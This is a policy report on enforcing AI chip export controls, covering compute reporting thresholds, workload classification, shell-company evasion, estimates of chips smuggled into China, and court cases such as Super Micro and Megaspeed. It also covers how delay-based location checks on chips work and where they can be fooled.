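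If a customer splits the work between four providers, each report falls below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The customer does not need fast connections between the four sites, because it can train for three weeks at the first, copy the partly trained model to the second and continue there. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would need a way to share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud. An auditor could add the four reports together if they all named the same customer, but if the customer used a different shell company at each provider, the auditor would first have to discover that the companies were connected.

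This trick does not work against the November rule, because the customer would have 10,000 chips at each site in turn, far more than 750. To stay under BIS's limit, it would have to spread the chips over at least 14 data centres at the same time. The connections between them would be much slower than those inside one building, which is a serious handicap for training a large model. If the customer joined the sites well enough to train one model, BIS might argue that they were linked and count them together. The definition seems to be written for sites run by one operator, so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed if the 14 sites had unrelated landlords.

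An auditor can avoid arguments about what share of peak performance the chips reached by assuming that every chip ran at 100 per cent. The customer would then gain nothing by understating its use. But the estimate for the customer in the example would be two and a half times the true figure, and some companies would have to explain training runs that never reached the threshold.

The length of the numbers used in training can cause another error. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on eight-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the provider calculates from the chip's 16-bit peak speed but the customer trains with eight-bit numbers, the record could miss half the operations. BIS's measure avoids this problem by multiplying the chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so halving the length and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged.

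Missing chip-hours are harder to hide if the auditor has evidence from outside the company. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts before cooling, so a data centre that reported half its real chip-hours would have an electricity bill far too large for its declared work. The auditor can also compare the reported hours with the number of chips. The 2,000 chips in Malaysia provide at most 4.32 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the company should be able to assign every hour to a customer, its own work, repairs or idle time. This check only works if the auditor knows how many chips are in the building, so a location check or an inventory would make the accounting more reliable.

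### What a provider can see without reading the data

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. It knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power they use. Depending on how it rents out the machines, it may also see how much data passes between the chips and how full their memory is.

Workload classification means using this information to guess what kind of job is running. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks, with heavy traffic between them at regular intervals. A chatbot is busier when its users are awake, and its chips work in smaller groups. Much of a traditional recommender system's work is looking up items in very large tables, so it uses a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does.

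Researchers have tested whether measurements of a computer system can reveal what it is running, but they have not tested this on smugglers. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) measured the electricity that a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory drew while running various scientific programs. They could recognise particular programs from the power readings alone, with precision and recall of up to 95 per cent. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and colleagues (2022) released labelled records from a university computing centre so that others could try to distinguish between AI jobs using readings such as chip and memory use. Their main aim was to help computing centres run more efficiently.

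The users in these experiments did not try to disguise their work. A customer could do so by adding pointless calculations, changing the rhythm of the job or running something harmless on the same chips. Disguise costs money, however. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the 90-day job would cost $54 million. Making a fifth of the work pointless would add at least $10 million, which might deter a start-up but not a government.

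False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, five of them are secretly training forbidden models, and the classifier catches all five but also flags 5 per cent of the others. The provider would have about 55 customers to investigate, about 50 of them innocent. Such a classifier could help an auditor decide whom to question first, but a provider could not fairly cut off a customer just because it was flagged.

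The exemption for recommender systems may soon require providers to tell them apart from language models. Recommender systems increasingly resemble language models, so their power use and network traffic may also look similar. A provider whose Chinese tenant claims the exemption could check the claim against power and traffic readings, but it may have to rely on the tenant's business records and signed statement.

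Those records offer only weak protection. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing a customer's declared purpose with its actual line of business, so that a small biology laboratory renting a very large amount of computing power would be questioned. They rate this method "low" for effectiveness, because a serious offender could buy or set up a company whose business would justify the computing. They rate audits of the computing itself "medium". In September 2026 they classed such audits as novel, meaning that nobody was yet using them for export controls or any other verification system.

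Two related efforts are further along. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as trusted buyers must keep an inventory of their chips and report twice a year, though an inventory does not show what the chips are used for. The Emirati AI company G42 is developing a framework to make the use of computing power more transparent within Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

### Privacy and cost

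Customers have reason to dislike these reports even if nobody reads their data. A rival who saw that a company's computing tripled in March could infer that it had begun training a new model. If providers shared customer records to catch people who split their work among several companies, each provider would learn something about the others' business. The reports would also end up in one place, and a government that held them could use them for purposes other than export control.

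Supporters can answer part of this objection by checking fewer customers and collecting less information. Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers in places with a high risk of misuse who use more than a set number of chip-hours, and the reports would contain totals instead of code or data. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, including someone renting one small server for a website. A high threshold protects most people's privacy, but a company large enough to exceed it would still have to trust the people who handled its records.

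The cost also depends heavily on the threshold. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer with 750 chips pays more than $16 million a year. A $50,000 background check would be about 0.3 per cent of that, while even a $50 check would be hard to justify for a customer who spends $100 a year. The November rule's threshold is high enough that the first comparison applies. But providers must also look for groups of customers below the threshold that share a hidden owner.

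BIS would also have to pay staff to read the reports, follow up the suspicious ones and review licence applications for data centres around the world. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, more than double its 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They suggest that private auditors could do much of the checking and that software could compare the documents.

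### Shell companies and dishonest providers

Shell companies are the most serious weakness in any system that depends on checking customers' identities. A Chinese developer could rent 160 H200s through each of five companies with different directors and addresses. The developer would then have 800 chips, enough to exceed BIS's limit, but each company would look like a modest business spending about $3.5 million a year. If the company registers didn't list the real owner, commercial screening services would not find the connection.

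The five companies would still have to behave like separate businesses. If they were working on one model, their chips would exchange large amounts of data, and the provider could see that traffic even if it could not read the data. If they worked separately, the developer would have five small clusters instead of one large one. A new company with no employees, no products and $3.5 million to spend on computing is also suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even when people can evade it, because each evasion costs money and creates another chance of discovery.

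None of this helps much if the provider is part of the scheme. A dishonest data-centre company could invent customers, alter its logs and describe a Chinese laboratory's training run as its own research. An auditor who checked the electricity bill and the number of chips would find no discrepancy, because the company would be lying only about who was using the machines. Signed records made on the chips would make the logs harder to alter, but would not identify the person behind the account. The auditor would need evidence from outside the company, such as bank records, a tip from an informant or a model released in China that nobody there had enough lawful computing power to train.

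## How many chips were diverted and which routes a location check would catch

The usefulness of any of these checks depends on how many chips are diverted and by what routes. The best-known estimate is that smugglers moved 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety gives that figure on a campaign page and values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, but gives no range for their number. The estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for CNAS. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with 140,000 in the middle of the distribution. At that figure, smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could be as low as 1 per cent or as high as 40.

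### How CNAS reached 140,000

Nobody has a list of smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, combines the values, and repeats this many times. They used the middle result as their estimate.

On the first route, sellers in China get chips from foreign resellers through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal counted about 70 such sellers advertising online in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number of sellers when they searched three Chinese websites, which had 132 relevant listings. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

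On the second route, smugglers run real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia as fronts. The model includes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20 per cent chance that they used both, and about a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

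The weakest assumption is the number of chips each seller moves. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers would move 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 a year together, which is most of the 140,000. But the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, the bottom of their range, which would make the total for 75 sellers only 15,000. They allowed for much higher sales because some reports described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, though they acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large deals.

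The online listings are also weak evidence, since some may be fake and the largest deals probably never appear on a public website. The second method relies mostly on guesses, such as the assumption that a smuggler would keep orders below 100,000 chips a year to stay out of the news. Grunewald and Fist also warn that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed, so they probably underestimated its difficulties. Yet they write elsewhere that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although under their model that is only more likely than not.

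In October 2023, the same two researchers had guessed that only hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS, 2023). They gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their estimate for 2024 later rose elevenfold, largely because journalists had begun to report much bigger deals.

### Later estimates share its inputs

The most detailed newer estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would make up most of that computing power.

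Epoch compares its results with the CNAS figure and an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
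| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first method, like the CNAS model, starts from sellers inside China. The second starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists believe smugglers diverted, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this count to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that only about a quarter of all diversion becomes known.

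The 25 per cent detection rate is based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. If 150,000 H100-equivalents on the list really reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies a total of 600,000, while 10 per cent implies 1.5 million and 80 per cent implies fewer than 190,000. Epoch considers any rate from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

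The three estimates are close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and how much each sold. If CNAS overestimated sales per seller, all three totals are probably too high. Epoch's list of alleged cases is better independent evidence, but nearly 90 per cent of its H100-equivalents come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed.

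### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 claimed to be the end user. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

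The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they give a firm figure only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. Epoch estimates that the full purchases included about 80,000 chips and assumes that between half and all of their value was diverted.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly got round them by using a "friendly" auditor and false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of replica servers for a company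 audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first alerted investigators.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or the total number of servers that reached China.

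### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company whose data centres are mainly in Malaysia. Epoch believes it is not Company-1. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had charged it with smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Megaspeed became widely known that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

The suspicion comes from a gap between two counts. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued servers containing only about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China or in warehouses the inspectors had not visited, so Epoch allows for between zero and 50,000 diverted chips.

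According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not give a number. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc also describes Malaysian trade records that show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Those records cast doubt on the sales ban, but they are not evidence that the chips went on to China.

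The American inquiry began in 2024, before this reporting. The Commerce Department opened it after noticing suspicious activity through its own monitoring, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports about the company, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

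Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. According to Thairath, its imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, and it did not explain where the money came from. Neither fact proves diversion, but a supplier could have asked about both before shipping.

Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. The police did find that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role, and they warned her and barred her from returning.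 Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to fully inventory its chips. A published list of serial numbers and locations that outsiders could check would do more to settle the matter than anything either side has released so far.

### Singapore's fraud case and smaller schemes

In another Singaporean case, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that went to Malaysia, in transactions worth $390 million. Fortune (2025) reports that the government acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request. The home affairs minister said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information, according to a transcript from the ministry.

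In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced more charges, including fraud and money laundering, against four people, as well as charges against four companies. Three of the companies belong to the Aperia group. Alan Wei Zhaolun, an Aperia executive, pleaded not guilty (Hess, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, 2026). Epoch's list includes about 15,600 chips from this case. The main charges are for lying to suppliers, so even a conviction might not establish how many of those chips reached China.

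The other American prosecutions from 2025 were much smaller. Epoch lists 1,776 H100s in the case of the company Hao Global, where a plea deal indicates that the chips reached China. It also lists about 1,600 chips for ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s in a case named after Janford Realtor. Together, the three cases account for less than 3 per cent of the chips on the list.

Larger cases followed in 2026. On 1 October, US agents arrested a California technology company owner accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Taiwan has charged nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

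One scheme is known only from journalism. Grunewald and Fist summarise an account in The Information of a Chinese company that ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the buyer set up a local shell company with its own website and email address. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff inspected them, before shipping them to China.

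### Which check would have revealed each case

The table assumes that every chip can respond to a location check, that checks happen monthly, and that the signal is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. It treats the allegations as true only to show what each method would have found.

| Route and case | Location check | On-site audit | Customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end user: Super Micro | Yes, if silence from servers in storage counts as a failure | Only if inspectors switched on the servers | Possibly, but false leases allegedly hid the lack of space |
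| Resale through a third country: Singapore's fraud case | Yes, if the servers went on to China | Yes, if inspectors followed the servers to Malaysia | Possibly, if the supplier contacted the declared end user |
| A shell company's data centre: the 2,400 H100s | Yes, but only after the chips left | Not while the chips were there | Probably, since the buyer was a new company with no real business |
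| A cloud company with missing chips: Megaspeed | Yes, if the chips are in China | It found a gap, but not where the chips were | It could have raised questions about money and capacity |
| Lawful rental: a Beijing laboratory using chips in Malaysia | No | No, because all the chips are there | Yes, if the ownership records are honest |

The shell-company case shows the clearest advantage of a location check over an audit. The smugglers only had to keep the chips in Malaysia until the inspectors left, but they could not have kept passing monthly location checks after moving the chips to China.

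The Super Micro case is less clear. A replica server cannot sign a reply, so the stickers would not have helped against a remote check. However, Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers in a warehouse, and a chip in a crate cannot reply either. If the rules excuse chips in storage, a smuggler can keep claiming that the servers are waiting for a building to be finished. Requiring a first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery would prevent this, but it would also inconvenience honest buyers whose construction is late.

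A location check could also help an innocent company. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in Malaysian warehouses, the company could switch on a few hundred chosen at random and verify their locations. That would be much better evidence than a statement that someone has seen the boxes.

Location checks may be less useful than the known cases suggest, because almost all of those cases involve moving chips. Epoch's figures don't include the computing power that Chinese companies obtained by renting chips abroad. Now that large rentals need a licence, some of those companies may turn to smugglers, whom a location check could catch, but others may rent through shell companies, which a location check would miss.

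### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Investigators are more likely to catch some smugglers than others. Big orders attract attention, and the order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia. American prosecutors can most easily reach people who live or do business in the United States. Journalists mostly find sellers who advertise, so they are likely to miss a Chinese company that brings in chips for its own use through a foreign subsidiary. Epoch guesses that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through middlemen, but its evidence comes mainly from the cases that journalists and prosecutors found.

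If investigators catch large smuggling schemes more often than small ones, estimates based on known cases can be far off. Suppose 10 large schemes each move 20,000 chips and 100 small ones each move 500, for a total of 250,000 chips. Investigators catch half of the large schemes but only one in twenty of the small ones, so they find 10 of the 110 schemes and 102,500 of the chips. Multiplying those chips by 11, because one scheme in 11 was caught, would give an estimate of more than 1.1 million, over four times the true total. Assuming that the known cases were nearly all of the smuggling would miss more than half of the chips.

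Prosecutions also lag behind the crimes, so a list of cases in 2026 mostly describes smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Commerce, for example, began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and more than two years later there were still no charges. The Commerce and Justice Departments have charged 17 people in six semiconductor investigations under the current Trump administration, but a rise in charges can reflect more investigators as easily as more smuggling.

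Estimates can be too high if missing chips never reached China or if two reports count the same chips. For example, the Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July 2025, but Epoch cannot tell how many of those were also in the Super Micro servers covered by the indictment. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* nevertheless argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics at once. That is a good reason to think investigators miss a lot of smuggling, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

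### Data that would settle the scale

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of exported chips. Suppose American companies have shipped a million chips to Southeast Asia. Inspectors could pick 1,000 serial numbers at random and require each owner to produce the chip or a signed reply from it. If owners could not account for 30, inspectors could estimate that about 30,000 of the million chips were missing, with a margin of error from roughly 19,000 to 41,000, a far narrower range than CNAS or Epoch could offer. Inspectors would still have to find out how many of the missing chips were in China and how many their owners had scrapped, lost or resold nearby.

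To draw such a sample, BIS would need to know who owns each chip now. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled AI computers move or change hands abroad within three months. CSIS suggests certifying distributors, using approved shipping companies and replacing paper shipping documents with digital ones. A smuggler could falsify any of these records, but inspectors could check a random selection of entries.

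Serial numbers from smuggled servers inside China would help identify the routes, because Nvidia and the server builders could match them to their shipping records and find the last honest buyer. Researchers traced Western chips to Russia in a similar way after Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian weapons. As Grunewald and Fist point out, nobody in China has a comparable reason to look, and Chinese law limits what BIS can investigate there.

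Location checks could supply much of the missing data on diversion, which is one reason Grunewald and Fist recommend them. Investigating a random sample of the chips that failed to respond would show how many had been diverted, since the share that failed to respond would not measure smuggling directly. Chips sold before the checks began would remain uncounted unless their owners agreed to install the software.

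## How well signal delay can verify a chip's location

A location check could expose several of the known smuggling routes, but only if it can tell Malaysia from China. The method that researchers favour measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in the glass of a fibre-optic cable. In one millisecond (ms), a thousandth of a second, a signal in fibre covers 200 km. If a reply arrives 1 ms after the question went out, the chip is at most 100 km away. In general:

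greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Engineers had long used this limit to locate computers on the internet. In 2024, Brass and Aarne applied it to chip exports in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### One check, step by step

An unsigned implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report. In outline, a check would work like this:

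1. The machine that houses the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that its maker issued at the factory.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark server stops timing, checks the signature and converts the time into a greatest possible distance.
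5. It repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the system works out which area fits all the distances.

The number has to be random. If the chip's owner could predict it, they could have the chip sign it in advance and send the answer early, which would make the chip look closer than it was. The server keeps the fastest reply because congestion can only slow a signal down. Since the landmark server does the timing, the chip does not need an accurate clock.

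Suppose the owner of the 2,000 chips in the earlier example says they are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 5 ms, so that chip is within 500 km of it. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 ms through fibre, and more than 13 ms even over a radio or laser link at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is therefore not in China.

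A second server narrows the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 3.5 ms, the chip must also be within 350 km of that city. The Singapore measurement rules out Penang, in northern Malaysia, and the Kuala Lumpur measurement rules out Jambi, an Indonesian city inside the Singapore circle. Servers narrow the area best when they surround the site. The scheme in *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which checks where websites' servers are, therefore picks three verifiers that enclose the claimed location.

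The chip could also time the exchange itself. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chip contacts the landmark server without identifying itself, calculates its position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would reveal less about the owner, but the system would depend on the chip's clock, which the owner might try to tamper with.

### Delay that owners can add or remove

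If the chip in Johor answered in 60 ms, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes India, Japan and nearly all of China. The slow reply would not be evidence that the chip is in China, because the data centre's operator could have delayed it or the line may have been congested. The check can confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't prove that a chip has been smuggled.

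IAPS therefore recommends a fixed time limit. If a chip misses the limit, officials can no longer rule out that it is in a restricted country. This gives them a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the chip is there. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) points out that an owner who slowed down every reply would also make the area of possible locations suspiciously large.

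Researchers and supporters disagree about whether a smuggler can also make a reply faster. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) argues that attackers can add delay to a signal but cannot reduce it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that attackers can reduce it by using private fibre lines. Both are partly right, because a private line can avoid much of the delay that detours and queues add to ordinary internet traffic, but it can't carry a signal faster than light.

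A private line could help a smuggler if the operators base the time limit on ordinary internet traffic. Suppose they find that such traffic from 2,000 km away takes at least 40 ms, so they accept any reply under 30 ms. A chip in Hainan with a direct line to Singapore might reply in a little over 20 ms and pass. If the operators accepted only replies under 13 ms, the chip would fail no matter what line it used.

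Many published methods rely on ordinary traffic. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes an early one in which landmark servers at known locations time signals to each other to calculate how much distance a given delay usually represents. The unsigned plan proposes a more cautious version, using a curve that covers about 95 per cent of observed cases. This calibration gives a smaller, more useful estimate of the area where a chip could be, but it assumes that a cheater's traffic behaves like everyone else's.

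A system can calculate either an outer limit on a chip's location or a best guess, and the outer limit is safer for catching smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues mention methods that search for the single point that best fits all the distance estimates, but added delay can distort this kind of guess. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. With an outer limit, added delay can only enlarge the circles within which the chip must lie.

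An attacker could also take over the landmark servers. According to research that IAPS cites, controlling a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes signed timing messages and a way of combining them that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants. A simpler precaution is to keep landmark servers out of China. Export officials don't need any there because they only have to show that chips are close to permitted places.

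### Detours, signing time and slack

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that could pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km. Some routes are much worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A 356 ms reply places a chip within 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

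After testing real network timings, Brass and Aarne thought strict limits might often fail to confirm nearby chips, perhaps in more than half of cases. One cause is the connection between a building and the wider internet, which adds about 5 ms according to earlier measurements cited in *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning*. If all of that delay falls within the round trip, it adds 500 km to the distance limit. A chip in Johor that would otherwise reply in 5 ms would take 10 ms, still fast enough to rule out Hainan.

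The chip also needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 20 ms, the chip in Johor would answer in 25 ms, and the resulting limit of 2,500 km would no longer exclude Hainan. The landmark server could subtract the usual signing time, but only if no chip of that type could sign faster. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids most of this problem. The chip and the server agree on a temporary key beforehand, so the timed reply needs only an encryption that takes about 10 microseconds, which adds about 1 km to the limit.

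A steady delay does less harm than an unpredictable one. If honest replies from a site always take 8 ms, the operators can set the limit just above that. If they range from 8 to 18 ms, the limit has to be at least 18, and a smuggler with a very fast connection has 10 ms to exploit. Rajaraman and colleagues express this as a formula:

distance a smuggler could hide = signal speed × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

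Ten milliseconds of slack in the time limit could hide 1,000 km of distance. One proposal puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the timed message bypasses the data centre's computers and network. In simulations, the gap between the time limit and the fastest honest reply was 39.28 ms on an ordinary 5G service but 2.60 ms on one designed for low delay. On the low-delay service, the check rejected every reply that had travelled an extra 300 km by fibre, whereas on the ordinary service it did so only at 2,000 km. The simulations covered only one chip in an otherwise idle radio cell. The design would need new chips and a private 5G cell at every approved site.

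Their rule for handling late replies from honest chips would be easier to adopt. They set the time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 is too slow, and flag a chip only if at least nine of its last 1,000 replies miss the limit. If the failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag in each set of 1,000 replies. But on the real internet, a broken cable could delay hundreds of replies in a row. Officials would need to check whether other machines in the area had also slowed down.

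### What the signature proves

Timing alone shows only that some computer near Singapore replied. A smuggler could send the AI chips to Shenzhen and leave a cheap machine in Johor to reply to the timing requests. Attestation prevents this by requiring a signature from the chip itself, so the message has to travel to the chip and back.

An AI chip usually can't contact a landmark server directly. In the unsigned plan, the host machine's main processor handles the connection and passes on messages that the AI chip has signed. The main processor must never hold a copy of the signing key, because a host machine in Johor could then reply for a chip that was no longer inside it. According to the plan, newer products place the two processors close together, which limits how far apart a cheater could move them.

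A stolen key would cause the same failure, so a location check is only as reliable as the chip's protection against physical attack.

Some researchers want to identify chips by small physical differences between them, as well as or instead of by their keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured tiny differences in how long each part of a chip takes to reach memory. Their method always told two Nvidia chips apart, but the chips were different models, and a smuggler would be more likely to substitute one H100 for another.

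Alpay and Alpay argue that such a fingerprint would also stop a nearby machine from answering for a distant chip. However, one of their full-chip measurements took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 250,000 km and back. That is too slow to establish the chip's location, although the fingerprint can still help identify which chip replied.

### What tests have measured

IAPS illustrated its proposal with an example based on real network timings, in which a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The average round trip between data centres in the two cities was 9.33 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. That rules out China but not parts of North Korea, which IAPS considered an implausible location because of its poor internet connections. From Shanghai, the round trip took 48.48 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km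 and does not rule out China.

The example would still work with a better connection. Shanghai is nearly 1,400 km from Osaka, so even a perfect fibre line would need about 14 ms for a round trip, while the reply from Tokyo took less than 10 ms. But these were ordinary timings between cooperative data centres, and IAPS did not test an AI chip.

Engineers have since demonstrated the method on an H100. *The Chip Security Act*, a July 2025 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, says a small team of generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks with readily available software. Transformer reports that the prototype used rented Google servers as landmarks. The demonstration is strong evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed check, but neither account describes an attempt to fool the check.

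The foundation also gives such methods a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), which does not support its conclusion that they can identify the right country almost perfectly. Half of the estimates are further off than that, and even a circle of that radius around Johor Bahru includes Singapore and part of Indonesia, though it would still rule out China.

The unsigned plan cites a similar figure from a study in Europe, which was accurate to within 100 km using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. Another study reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Both places have dense, well-connected networks, so results could be worse in Southeast Asia, where officials most need the checks.

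Alpay and Alpay show how much the number and position of the landmarks matter. They measured network delays to rented machines containing AI chips, using public measurement devices around the world.

For a machine in Sofia, timings from 30 landmarks produced circles, the smallest with a radius of 3,168 km. That circle ruled out cities such as New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

The researchers used 169 landmarks to place a machine with a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the machine can be no more than 79 km from that landmark. The estimate for an older V100, based on 167 landmarks, was less precise, at within 270 km, because the nearest useful landmark was farther away. One landmark in the B200 test reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. Officials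 would have to verify the landmarks' positions before relying on them to locate chips.

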